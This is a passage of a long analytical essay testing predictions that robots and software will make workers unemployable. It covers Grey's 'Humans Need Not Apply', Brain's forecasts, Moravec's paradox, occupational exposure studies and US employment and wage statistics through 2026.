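Grey expected office workers to fare no better. He said employers had more to gain by replacing them because they cost more than low-skilled workers and there are more of them, and software could do their work without a robot body. He answered the objection that no programmer could write a program to do a complicated job by saying that programmers were now writing software that could learn, from examples or from a goal alone, to do things nobody knew how to program. He pointed to the New York Stock Exchange, where programs did most of the trading and the floor had become "largely a TV set", and to newspapers already printing stories written by software.

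Grey extended the argument to the professions. Much legal work consists of drafting documents and searching through masses of papers before a trial, and software could already search millions of emails in hours. IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was advising on lung cancer treatment at a New York hospital, though Grey allowed that some doctors would remain. He told people counting on creative work that machines could do it too, and revealed that a program had composed the video's background music. He also argued that very few people have ever made a living from art, since it depends on popularity and an audience can only pay attention to so many artists. The second argument is stronger because it would hold even if machines never wrote good music.

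Near the end, Grey shows a list of American occupations in order of size. Barker, in *Humans Need Not Apply*, notes that the first fairly new occupation on the list is computer programmer, at number 33. The 32 above it account for 45 percent of the workforce, which Grey compares with the 25 percent unemployment of the Great Depression. People have often misread the 45 percent figure. CareerArc's *Humans Need Not Apply*, a recruiting firm's blog post, turned it into a possible unemployment rate within 20 years. It is only the share of workers in those 32 occupations, and it is unrelated to the Oxford estimate of 47 percent from the year before. Job losses in those occupations alone would produce Depression-level unemployment only if more than half of their workers lost their jobs and found no other work.

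Grey used the list mainly to argue that new kinds of jobs have never amounted to much, but it doesn't support that very well. An occupation can keep its name while the work changes, and a nurse or a secretary in 2014 spent much of the day on tasks that did not exist in 1914. Old occupations can also absorb people. When American farms shed their workers, many of those workers' children went into occupations that were already old, becoming teachers, shop assistants and nurses. The claim that nothing will replace the lost jobs also requires old occupations to stop growing, and a list from a single year can't show that.

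Grey ended the video by asking what to do when large parts of the population are "unemployable through no fault of their own", but he did not answer. He called automation inevitable, and neither good nor bad. Of the thesis's claims, he argued that job losses would be large and that new jobs would not replace the lost ones. He thought office workers were at least as tempting a target for automation as low-wage workers. He did not discuss who would own the machines. "Unemployable" suggests permanence, but his only argument for it was a remark that it would be hard to put a hundred million more people through expensive higher education.

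A week before the video came out, the Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) had brought the word "underclass" back into the discussion of machines. Black Press USA's *Will Robots Create Unemployable Masses?* reported that, of nearly 1,900 technology experts and enthusiasts, 48 percent expected robots to displace a great many jobs by 2025 and 52 percent did not. Vice reported that Pew had found robots certain to cause inequality, perhaps riots, and "a permanent, unemployable ‘underclass’". But the original sentence, reprinted in the blog post *The Middle Is Moving To The Bottom*, attributes this fear only to people who already expected heavy displacement, and Pew did not endorse it.

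### The comparison with horses

The most influential part of the video is a conversation between two horses in the early 1900s. One worries that engines will make horses unnecessary. The other replies that technology has only made their lives easier. It points out that horses no longer carry mail across the continent or charge into battle, says that city work is comfortable, and predicts that if cars catch on, there will be new jobs for horses that nobody can yet imagine. The American horse population peaked in 1915 and then fell steeply.

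The comparison was at least thirty years old. Wassily Leontief, who had won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1983 that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production in the way that horses had lost theirs on farms when tractors arrived. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. For a long time new machines took some work away from horses and created other work for them, so their history gave no warning of what was coming.
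2. Horses had little to sell except strength. Once engines supplied strength for less than the price of hay and a stable, hardly anyone had a reason to keep a working horse.
3. People sell strength and thought. Engines already supply most of the strength, and computers have begun to supply the thought.
4. Computers keep getting better and cheaper, much faster than people do.
5. So many people will eventually reach the point where a machine does anything they can do for less than it costs them to live.

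The history behind the horse comparison is sound. According to the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, railways replaced horses in long-distance haulage but created so much carting to and from stations that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. An economist studying horses in 1900 would have found that their work prospects had been good for a century. The example is a fair answer to the argument that people will always find new work because they always have, since it shows that a long run of good outcomes can end. It doesn't show that the run for human workers is about to end.

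Horses fell out of use when their upkeep came to cost more than their work was worth, even though feed had become cheaper. A reader of the essay pointed out that a horse could still plough as much land as ever. The value of a day's ploughing must therefore have fallen faster than the price of feed. The same thing could happen to people who lose none of their skill, if machines lower the price of their work faster than they lower the price of food and housing.

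The step from horses to people is doubtful. Engines could do almost all the work horses did, and horses couldn't retrain for other jobs. People can learn new work, and they keep thinking of new things to want. In his Wired essay *Better Than Human*, Kevin Kelly argued that automation creates new jobs, including ones that nobody knew they wanted done, and called this "the greatest genius of the robot takeover". Purdue University's *Robots unlikely to take big bites out of employment, expert says* (2014) suggests that the economist David Hummels was also sceptical. But as Brain had argued, a general-purpose robot could learn the new jobs too, so retraining helps only while people can still do some work better or more cheaply.

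### Who owns the robots

The economist Joshua Gans replied to Grey within days, in *The ownership of the machines* on Digitopoly. He observed that horses were capital, like carts, rather than labour, so replacing them hurt people who had invested in horses and helped people who had invested in wheels. A robot displaces a person, he argued, only if it does the job better and the person cannot compete even at the lowest wage the law or a decent life allows. He thought routine jobs met that test in 2014 but most of a lawyer's or a journalist's work did not.

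A reader who ran a company in the bankruptcy business thought the test too strict, because if a lawyer charges $1,500 to handle a bankruptcy and a program does it slightly worse for $50, most customers will take the program. That seems right, and it means machines can take a job well before they do it as well as people.

Gans's next reply was that people, unlike horses, are customers. If the unemployed had no income, businesses could make goods cheaply but would have nobody to sell them to. He was confident that governments would move money to the unemployed, since companies and consumers would both want it, and in a democracy the unemployed can vote for it. His readers pointed out that each company would prefer that the others pay the taxes, and that wanting something doesn't create a market for it. A person with ten cents can't offer more than ten cents, however cheaply a robot makes the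 thing. The reply therefore depends on the unemployed being able to vote for the transfers, which makes it a good one where elections are fair. That is presumably why Brain wrote rigged elections into *Manna*.

In the most original part of his post, Gans questioned the assumption that employers would buy the robot. He argued that a displaced worker would pay more for it, because without it the worker earns nothing, whereas an employer without a robot can still hire a worker who has one. His favourite example was the washing machine, which usually went to the person who had been doing the washing.

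But his conclusion doesn't follow in the simplest case. Suppose the robot produces $100 a day. If the worker owns it and hires it out, the worker keeps $40 and the employer keeps $60. If the employer owns it, the employer keeps the whole $100 and the worker gets nothing. Owning the robot is worth $40 a day to each of them, so they would bid the same amount and the one with more money would win. The worker could outbid the employer only by adding something the robot can't do alone, and a worker who can do that hasn't really lost the job. The washing machine is also a special case, because its buyers had been washing their own clothes without pay. Hired laundresses lost customers and had no claim on the machines.

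The answer that most people own very little is strongest here. One of Gans's readers cited an estimate that 85 people had as much wealth as the poorest 3.5 billion. He wrote that if their work lost its value, most people would have almost nothing left to buy with. Others answered that a robot which pays for itself can be rented or bought on credit. That would help someone with a steady trade, but a lender may hesitate when next year's robot will undercut this year's. The economist Noah Smith suggested a more direct solution, in which the government could buy every citizen a portfolio of shares at 18. His essay appeared in Westlake (2014), a collection for Nesta, a British innovation charity.

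These points show that people who lose their wages need not end up like the horses, though they don't refute the horse comparison as an argument about wages. Even RethinkX's *What do you mean by “this time we are the horses”?*, a recent defence of the comparison that applies it to humanoid robots, argues only that something cheaper will outcompete human labour, and rejects the idea that people must share the horses' fate.

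### Basic income

People who accepted Grey's forecast often added a remedy he had left out, a guaranteed basic income. Within weeks of the video's release, Meyers (2014) posted an edited text of its narration in *When human labor becomes obsolete* and called it the best case anyone could make for the policy. Icon's *Why the rise of the machines is nothing to be scared of* later traced growing calls for basic incomes and taxes on robots to the same worry about who would own the machines, and named Jeremy Corbyn and Bill Gates among those making them. Andrew Yang, a businessman who sought the Democratic nomination for US president in 2020, brought the idea to a national campaign. He proposed paying every adult citizen $1,000 a month, less than half of what Brain had suggested in 2003, at a cost of nearly $3 trillion a year before savings on other programmes. His reasoning matched that of the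 earlier books and videos, though it is hard to say how much he drew on any one of them. He told voters that machines had already taken millions of factory jobs and would soon take those of truck drivers, cashiers, call-centre staff and fast-food workers. He withdrew in February 2020 after the New Hampshire primary.

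## Why low-wage service work was expected to go first

Neither Brain nor Grey quite predicted that burger cooks and cleaners would lose their jobs first, though both are often remembered for it. In *Manna*, the managers lose their jobs before the cooks do. *Robotic Nation* names pilots as the first large group, and Grey thought employers had more to gain from automating offices.

Brain predicted that most of the unemployed would come from low-wage service work. He expected pilots to lose their jobs first, but they would hardly affect the total because their union had 66,000 members in a workforce of more than 100 million. He assumed they would take jobs at Wal-Mart, Target or McDonald's, and that the real trouble would begin when those employers automated too. Low-wage service work is therefore important to the thesis even if it is automated late, because people who lose better jobs often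 end up there. If it disappeared, they would have no lower-level jobs to take. Myrdal thought unskilled workers were already in that position by 1963.

### Brain's reasons

Part of the argument was that the industries automation had barely touched had the most jobs left to lose. Brain observed that restaurants, hotels and building sites in 2003 looked much as they had in 1950, except that builders now had nail guns. He estimated that at least half of American jobs were in industries like these. But engineers had automated farms and factories while making little progress in kitchens for fifty years, which could instead mean that kitchen work was harder to automate.

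Brain thought the work was easy. Employers had spent a century breaking jobs into pieces that "any warm body" could do, and he cited staff turnover of 300 to 400 percent in fast food as a sign of how easily they could replace people. The robots in his forecast can't think creatively, but he didn't believe that cleaning or cooking required creativity. He assumed that a job a person can learn in a day must also be simple for a machine.

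Brain thought robots lacked sight. To show how much people rely on it, he describes someone entering a dim room to turn on the light. The person has to find the switch, work out whether it is a toggle, a button or a dial, guide a finger to it, and look for a lamp if there is no switch. In the story, by contrast, hands with fine control are "easy to create".

The vision each job requires explains Brain's predicted order of job losses better than wages do. He put pilots first because an aeroplane can use radar instead of eyes. Shops can put bar codes and radio tags on every shelf and product, so a stocking robot needs only simple vision, and he expected such robots in 2015. Restaurants and hotels are less orderly, so they would need robots that can recognise whatever is in front of them, which he expected in about 2030. Brain thought this one advance would put millions of cleaners, building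 workers and shop staff out of work.

He estimated when the advance would come by extrapolating computing power. He expected a $500 games machine in 2020 to perform about 10 trillion operations a second, and a later home computer to match the human brain, which he rated at a quadrillion. Sony's PlayStation 5, released in November 2020 for $500, roughly matched his forecast for price and speed but had less than a thousandth of the storage he predicted.

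Brain used chess to argue that faster computers would lead to lost jobs. For decades, people had predicted that computers would never beat good players, but the machines eventually became fast enough to win. He expected "the exact same thing" to happen in the job market between 2030 and 2040. In 2008, he told The Christian Science Monitor for its article *Robots set to overhaul service industry, jobs* that robots working around the clock for less money would inevitably replace millions of service workers. The robots in that article gave directions in a Japanese shopping centre and carried linen around American hospitals.

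Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that software caught up with people at identifying objects in photographs during the 2010s, within the twenty years Brain had allowed for significant progress. In *Manna*, inexpensive computer vision leads to a large number of working robots, but this did not happen. A robot that can recognise a wet glass still has to pick it up without dropping or crushing it, which Brain had assumed was easy.

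### The payback sum

Brain also wrote that by 2030 a humanoid robot would cost about $10,000 and replace three employees who each worked six hours a day, and that the owner would recover the price in four months.

Three six-hour shifts a day for 120 days make 2,160 hours, so $10,000 works out to about $4.63 an hour. The federal minimum wage was $5.15 when Brain wrote, so an owner paying the minimum would have recovered the money slightly sooner, in 108 days. Brain's wage assumption was a little cautious, but his other assumptions favored the robot. He assumed that it would work as fast as a person, always have something useful to do, never break down and need nobody to watch it.

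Robots at about this price now exist. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid robot for homes, at $20,000. If a restaurant could use one, and its staff earned $15 an hour, roughly what American fast-food work paid in the mid-2020s, the robot would save $270 a day on Brain's assumptions and pay for itself in 74 days. Its price equals 1,333 hours of pay at $15, compared with 1,942 hours at the 2003 minimum wage for the robot Brain imagined for 2030.

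The result changes once the sum includes speed, upkeep and supervision:

daily saving = (hours × speed × wage) − upkeep − supervision

The table gives speed as a fraction of a person's. It assumes that the robot runs 18 hours a day, upkeep costs $4,000 a year (about $11 a day), and a supervisor who costs $20 an hour divides their time equally among several robots. The upkeep and supervision costs are guesses, but some supervision is realistic, because 1X planned to have staff steer Neo remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

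| Speed compared with a person | Robots per supervisor | Daily saving | Time to recover $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | $223 | 3 months |
| Half | 10 | $88 | 7½ months |
| Half | 4 | $34 | 19 months |
| Half | 2 | −$56 | Never |
| One third | 4 | −$11 | Never |

If the robots work at half speed, one supervisor has to look after at least three of them before the owner saves any money. The purchase price, which Brain emphasised, matters much less than how often the robots need help.

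The table still favors the robot, because it assumes 18 hours of suitable work every day. A small restaurant may have only two or three hours of mopping. To replace three employees there, the robot must do nearly everything they do, including unblocking a toilet and dealing with an angry customer. Otherwise the owner will still need somebody on shift. An airport has enough floor to keep a machine busy all night, so a robot that only cleans floors could pay for itself there long before any robot could run a small restaurant.

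Low pay also makes automation less attractive. The half-speed robot that needs a quarter of a supervisor's time would pay for itself in 46 days instead of 19 months if it replaced people earning $60 an hour. Brain drew the opposite conclusion, that minimum-wage jobs were "perfect for replacement", because fast-food companies were so keen to cut labour costs. He cited about 60 that had backed a bill letting states disregard the federal minimum wage. That is good evidence that the companies cared about wages, but they would still compare the cost of a robot with the wages they paid.

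### Moravec's paradox

Years before Brain wrote, the roboticist Hans Moravec had identified the weak point in the expectation that low-wage service work would be automated first. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes experiments in the early 1970s in which researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned were doing about as well as first-year university students, but the best programs for controlling a robot took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

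Moravec concluded that reasoning is much easier for computers than perceiving and acting, an idea now known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the human brain have become very good at it. Abstract reasoning may be less than a hundred thousand years old, and people do it rather badly. They think playing chess is harder than picking up a chess piece because everyone can pick up a piece.

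Moravec also used chess as an example, but to make the opposite point from Brain. Carnegie Mellon University had built two desk-sized computers that played at the level of the top 100 players in the world, but someone had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move the pieces would have been complicated and unreliable. Computers' success at chess therefore gave Brain little evidence about when machines would be able to clear a table.

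If Moravec was right, the fact that many people can do an "unskilled" job is a poor guide to how hard it would be to automate. Cleaning a hotel room requires no diploma, but the cleaner has to recognise hundreds of objects, decide which are rubbish, and handle sheets that fall differently each time.

Moravec still thought manual work was at risk from automation. He estimated from the wiring of the retina that ten trillion operations a second would match a human brain, a hundredth of Marshall Brain's later figure, and he expected computers to reach that speed within fifty years. He forecast general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, and more adaptable ones between 2010 and 2020 that would "find jobs everywhere". By his estimate, the PlayStation 5 has the computing power of a human brain, but that power alone isn't enough for a robot to wash dishes. Moravec was right about which problems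 were hard, but like Brain he expected more computing power to solve them roughly on schedule.

His article also suggests that low-wage service jobs could disappear without any robots. Computers were already replacing clerks, secretaries and managers in 1993, and he pointed out that offices with fewer people need less catering, cleaning and maintenance. In that case, office workers would lose their jobs first and service workers would follow.

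The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts the paradox altogether. In his essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has ever tested it and that it can't predict which problems will be easy for AI. He thinks it mostly reflects what AI researchers consider worth working on. This objection is serious because plenty of tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as adding two small numbers, and plenty are hard for both, such as forecasting the weather a month ahead. If researchers seldom discuss those tasks, the remaining examples would show a pattern that the full list does not.

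Erdil is more willing to use the paradox as a rough guide to which jobs will be hard to automate, though he calls the result speculative. Narayanan's objection is a reason not to use it to predict that cooks and cleaners will be automated last. But the objection doesn't make Brain's assumption sound, because one well-known task that people find easy and machines couldn't do for decades is enough to show that ease for people is an unreliable guide to ease for machines.

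### Routine tasks

Economists reached a similar view of service work by studying what employers used computers for. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), published in the same year as *Manna*, defined a task as routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. Adding up accounts is routine, and so is fitting a windscreen at a fixed point on an assembly line. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had observed that "we can know more than we can tell", and many everyday tasks are not routine because the people who do them can't fully explain how.

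The theory sorts work into four groups and makes a prediction for each. Computers would replace people in routine office tasks, such as record-keeping, and in routine manual tasks, such as repetitive assembly. They would make people more productive at nonroutine thinking and persuading, as in medicine, law and management. They would have little effect on nonroutine manual work, such as cleaning and truck driving. The theory still implied that computers would replace some low-wage service workers, such as cashiers, who handle repetitive information and whose work computers had already begun to take over.

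Autor and colleagues expressed the core of this in a formula:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is nonroutine labour, C is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each kind of work matters. The formula adds computer capital to routine labour, so either can replace the other. An hour of routine work therefore can't earn more than it costs to have a computer do the same amount. As computers get cheaper, routine pay falls with their price and some workers switch to nonroutine work. Nonroutine work becomes more valuable, because lawyers and managers get more done when searching and calculating are cheap. The formula leaves out cleaning and driving because computers were expected to have little effect on them.

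To test the theory, they used a government dictionary of occupations to score how much of each kind of task Americans did at work between 1960 and 1998. They ranked the scores against those of 1960, so every average started at the 50th percentile. By 1998 the average for nonroutine tasks that involve dealing with people had risen to the 62nd percentile, and the average for routine office tasks had fallen to the 44th. Industries that adopted computers fastest shifted the most, and the shift was small in the 1960s, before computers were common. Nonroutine manual work also declined, to the 41st percentile, but it fell fastest in the 1960s and hardly at all in the 1990s, which suggests computers were not the main reason.

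The paper is about routine tasks and does not rank jobs by pay. Later work made the link to middle wages prominent. In *Lousy and Lovely Jobs* (2007), the economists Maarten Goos and Alan Manning found that Britain had added jobs mainly at the top and bottom of the pay scale and lost them in the middle, where many clerks and machine operators worked. If computers push these workers into lower-paid jobs, low-wage service work grows at first, the reverse of what the thesis predicts.

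Under the theory, cleaners and drivers were safe from automation because nobody could write down the rules for what they do. Its examples of tasks beyond a computer included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque. Machines now do both, having learned from examples instead of written rules, much as Grey said they would, so the theory's reason for thinking manual service work is safe no longer holds. Robots may still be too clumsy or expensive, but engineers can reduce both problems year by year.

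A footnote in the paper describes another route to automation, citing the economist Herbert Simon's 1960 observation that controlling a machine's surroundings can substitute for flexibility. A dishwasher can't handle plates the way a person does, so people load them into a rack and the machine only has to spray water. Cash machines similarly took over much of a bank teller's work without being able to verify a signature or chat. Brain's tagged supermarket shelves follow the same principle, and they are probably a better guide to the near future of service jobs than his humanoids are. An employer who wants fewer cashiers can have customers enter their own orders, which doesn't require a robot that can do a cashier's job.

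### Estimates of exposure

From 2013, researchers tried to estimate every occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work a technology could do. The most famous attempt is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Maike Osborne of Oxford University. It is the source of the claim that 47 percent of American jobs are at high risk of automation.

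Frey and Osborne began by asking machine-learning experts which of 70 occupations a computer could fully take over. They then trained a statistical model to predict those answers from nine ratings of each occupation in a US government database. The ratings covered dexterity, work in cramped spaces, creativity, and social skills such as negotiation, all of which they thought would be difficult to automate. The model estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated, and 47 percent of American workers were in occupations that scored above 70 percent. Frey and Osborne thought these jobs might be automatable within "a decade or two" but said they were not estimating how many would actually be automated.

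Their results roughly supported Brain's order. Low-paid occupations had the highest risk on average. Cashiers scored 97 percent, restaurant cooks 96 and waiters 94, while software developers scored about 4. Janitors scored 66 percent, just below the high-risk threshold.

The dexterity ratings are a reason to distrust that order. The database uses a scale made for people, on which packing oranges into crates as fast as possible counts as medium dexterity and open-heart surgery as high. A kitchen or cleaning job gets a modest rating because most people have steady enough hands to do it. Moravec argued that abilities most people share can be extremely hard to build into machines, so the study may have counted some of the hardest work for robots as fairly easy to automate.

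Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn made a different objection in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same job. Arntz and her colleagues instead estimated each worker's risk from a survey of what individual workers did. The share of jobs at high risk fell to 9 percent, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. Frey and Osborne had put the risk for retail sales staff at 92 percent, for example, but only 4 percent of those workers did their jobs with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact.

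Much of the gap between 47 and 9 percent comes from how individual workers' risks are spread around the 70 percent cutoff for high risk. If all 100 people in an occupation have a risk of 75 percent, all 100 count as high-risk. If half have a risk of 85 percent and half 65 percent, the average is the same but only 50 count. The lower figure is a more believable estimate of how many whole jobs a machine could take over. It may still understate the threat, because an employer can rearrange the work, giving all the customer contact to one person and the rest to a machine. In both studies, however, low-paid workers faced the greater risk.

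*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, reversed that result for language models. It counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality. People and GPT-4 both rated the tasks in each occupation. The study found that about 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent had at least half. Exposure generally rose with pay, and dishwashers and short-order cooks were among the few occupations with no exposed tasks.

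Frey and Osborne had asked about any computer-controlled equipment, including robots, while Eloundou and her colleagues asked only about software that works with language, which can't do physical tasks such as washing dishes. The later result therefore doesn't by itself show that Frey and Osborne were wrong about cooks. The economist Michael Webb had already shown how much the choice of technology matters in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020), which compared the wording of patents for three technologies with the wording of job descriptions. Low-paid jobs were the most exposed to robots, middle-paid ones to ordinary software, and highly paid ones to AI. Because patents record what inventors hope to sell, his robot results show which jobs companies were aiming at, but not whether their robots could do them.

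Newer estimates mostly confirm that office work is more exposed for now. The International Labour Organization's 2025 index put a quarter of the world's workers in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, with clerical jobs the most exposed. Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked at which tasks people were already using Claude for at work, not just what AI could do in theory. In its March 2026 results, computer programmers ranked first, with about 75 percent of their tasks covered. Around 30 percent of workers had no measurable exposure, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers. These figures cover one company's customers, so they are better evidence of who uses a chatbot at work than of who could be replaced.

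*Agents, robots, and us* (2025), by the consultancy McKinsey, estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of American working hours, 44 percentage points through software agents and 13 through robots. Robots have a much smaller role in this estimate than Brain gave them, though it would grow if their hands improved. McKinsey sells advice about automation, and its estimate excludes the cost of the machines and the effort of reorganising a business around them.

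None of these figures predicts how many people will lose their jobs. A high score doesn't mean that the machine is cheaper than the worker, and the payback table shows how easily a capable robot can cost more than it saves. Most of the scores also don't distinguish a tool that helps a cook from one that replaces a cook, or account for new tasks.

Exposure estimates also leave out how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose that kitchen machines halve the labour in every meal at a restaurant chain with 100 cooks. The chain will need 50 cooks if sales don't change, 75 if cheaper meals raise sales by half, and 100 if they double sales, but the cooks' exposure is the same in all three cases.

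## Jobs and wages in the official statistics since 2003

The dates for several of Brain's forecasts have passed, and those forecasts were badly wrong. American shops had slightly more jobs in 2016 than in 2001, although he had expected them to lose 5 million, and airlines still employ pilots. His best-known forecasts, about restaurants and cleaning, start around 2030, so it is too early to judge them.

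### The forecasts that have come due

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, a federal agency, counts American jobs in several ways, and mixing the counts can produce false trends. The first three rows of the table use the bureau's *Employment for Retail Trade* and *Employment for Accommodation and Food Services*, which apply one definition to every year and include the self-employed. The other rows use its annual survey of employers by occupation. The figures in those rows are approximate because the bureau has changed its methods and some job categories since 2003.

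| Jobs, in millions | 2003 | 2016 | Latest year | Brain's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 16.14 | 16.62 | 16.11 (2025) | 5 million lost by 2016, or 10 million by about 2020 |
| Food services | 8.84 | 11.66 | 12.49 (2024) | Robots from about 2030 |
| Fast food only | 3.67 | 5.07 | 5.71 (2024) | Robots from about 2030 |
| Cashiers | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 (2023) | Part of the retail losses |
| Janitors and cleaners | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 (2023) | Robots from about 2030 |
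| Heavy-truck drivers | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 (2023) | All replaced by 2055 |
| Airline pilots | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 (2023) | Replaced from as early as 2015 |

Brain's first retail forecast covered the fifteen years from 2001. Retail had 16.41 million jobs at the start of that period and about 200,000 more at the end. In his second, he predicted 10 million retail layoffs in roughly five years from 2015. Retail lost about 900,000 jobs between 2015 and 2020, nearly 800,000 of them in 2020, when the pandemic closed shops. By 2025, it had regained two-thirds of the loss.

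He was partly right about the direction. Total employment grew by more than a fifth between 2003 and 2025, while retail employment didn't grow. Retail would have needed about 3.5 million more jobs in 2025 to keep its 2003 share of employment. Cashiers come closest to what he described, since their numbers peaked at about 3.6 million in the late 2010s and have fallen since.

Fast-food employment grew by 56 percent between 2003 and 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Brain had counted 3.5 million jobs in the industry and expected kiosks to take many of them before robots took the rest. Restaurants with table service have done worse. Subtracting fast food from the bureau's total for all restaurants leaves about 5.6 million jobs in 2019 and 5.4 million in 2024. An economist at the National Restaurant Association, quoted in Modern Restaurant Management's *The Tale the Numbers Tell*,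 linked the differences between kinds of restaurant to changes in how and where people eat out. If kiosks had been the main influence on restaurant jobs, fast food should have done worse than table service.

The most recent figures come from a narrower count, which covers only people on a payroll. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Retail Trade* shows retail employment falling from 15.74 million in December 2017 to 15.48 million in November 2026, a drop of less than 2 percent in nine years. The bureau's *All Employees, Food Services and Drinking Places* shows payroll jobs in food services rising from 10.6 million in April 2014 to 12.4 million in October 2026. Its *The Employment Situation* (2026) for October lists 1.47 million jobs in trucking, 574,000 in air transport and 2.31 million in building services, which include cleaning. None of the three had changed by much more than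 1 percent in a year.

Brain also forecast in his FAQ that by about 2013, as the main wave of robots began, there would be "growing unemployment that we cannot stop". Unemployment averaged 7.4 percent in 2013 and had halved by 2019.

### People out of work

Because the unemployment rate also falls when jobless people stop looking, the table sets it beside two employment rates.

| Percent | 2003 | 2010 | 2016 | Late 2026 |
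|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 6.0 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Employment rate, everyone aged 16 and over | 62.3 | 58.5 | 59.7 | 59.3 |
| Prime-age employment rate, ages 25 to 54 | 78.8 | 75.1 | 77.9 | 80 to 81 |

The last prime-age figure is an estimate. About 105.2 million of the roughly 130 million people aged 25 to 54 had jobs in October 2026.

The employment rate among Americans aged 25 to 54 has risen since 2003. The overall rate fell by three percentage points, which could seem to support the thesis, but a larger share of Americans are now past retirement age. The prime-age rate dropped sharply in the slump after 2008 and again in 2020, and recovered both times, though the first recovery took about a decade. If lost jobs were not being replaced, the rate would have kept falling in good years too.

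The unemployment rate can be misleading, as it was in the year to November 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) for that month reports that unemployment fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent over the year, even though 123,000 fewer people had jobs. The rate fell because the labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by about a million. If the labour force had stayed at its November 2025 size, with employment at its November 2026 level, unemployment would have been 4.6 percent. Some of the change may be statistical, because the bureau adopts new population estimates every January.

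*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) describes economists' reactions to that report as ranging from "celebratory to alarmed". Employers had cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics was untroubled because he thought most people who wanted a job already had one, so employers had few people left to hire.

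If machines were pushing people out of the labour force, many of those leaving should still say they want a job. The number of people outside the labour force who said so fell by 547,000 between October and November 2026, to 5.5 million. The number of discouraged workers, who believe there is no work for them, also fell, to 328,000. These declines support Weinberg's view only modestly, because a single month's survey is noisy. Adding all 5.5 million to the official unemployed gives 12.3 million people, about 1.8 times the official count. In 1964 the Triple Revolution committee put unemployment at twice the official count, so hidden joblessness is not obviously worse now than it was then.

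The prime-age rate also has limits. The bureau counts anyone who did any paid work during the survey week as employed, including the 4.5 million people in November who worked part-time but wanted full-time work. The rate leaves out people under 25, among whom new problems often appear first. It also combines men and women, so for decades women's entry into paid work hid a decline among men. About 94 percent of American men aged 25 to 54 had jobs in the mid-1960s, compared with about 86 percent in 2003 and a similar share in the mid-2020s. That decline is the best evidence in these statistics for a lasting loss of work, though most of it came before Brain wrote and economists disagree about how much machines contributed.

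Long spells of unemployment have also become more common. In November 2026, 28 percent of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, about twice the share Time reported for 1977. These 1.9 million people made up 1.1 percent of the labour force, far less than the half of the workforce in Brain's forecast.

### Growth at the bottom, shrinkage in the middle

The share of US working hours spent in low-wage service jobs grew by 30 percent between 1980 and 2005, after three decades in which it had been flat or falling. The economists David Autor and David Dorn documented this with census data in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market* (2013). They counted jobs that involve helping or caring for people, such as serving food, cleaning, guarding, hairdressing and looking after children, but not cashiers or truck drivers. Among workers who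 had never been to college, the share rose from about 13 to 20 percent. The share of hours in clerical and factory jobs, which paid mid-level wages, fell.

Autor and Dorn argued that computers were largely responsible. They divided the country into 722 local labour markets and measured how much routine work each had in 1980. If computers replace routine workers, and the less educated among them move into service jobs, both changes should be larger in places that began with more routine work. Those places did adopt computers faster, lose more routine jobs and gain more service jobs. Areas also attract different industries for other reasons, so Autor and Dorn repeated the test using each area's 1950 industry mix, which was set long before computers could have influenced it, and got a similar result.

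Service pay rose, even though an influx of displaced clerks and machinists should have pushed it down. Autor and Dorn argued that this happened because customers don't readily replace services with goods. When computers make goods cheaper, people spend some of what they save on restaurant meals and haircuts, which raises demand for the workers who provide them. This explanation applies only while machines can't cook the meals or cut the hair, so it gives no reason to expect service pay to keep rising once robots can do that work.

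The pattern may already have ended, without anything close to the collapse in low-paid service jobs that the thesis requires. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers found that growth in these jobs had stalled and that employment was shifting toward highly paid occupations. Consistent with this, food-service employment grew by less than 2 percent between 2019 and 2024.

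### Wage compression after 2020

Pay at the bottom then rose unexpectedly fast. Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew studied this in *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), using hourly wages from the government's monthly household survey. Their main measure divides the wage of a worker who earns more than 90 percent of others by that of a worker who earns more than only 10 percent. If the first earns $60 an hour and the second $12, the ratio is 5. If the higher wage then rises by 10 percent and the lower by 20 percent, the ratio falls to about 4.6. Economists call this narrowing wage compression. By 2023, wage compression had reversed more than a third of the increase in the gap since 1980.

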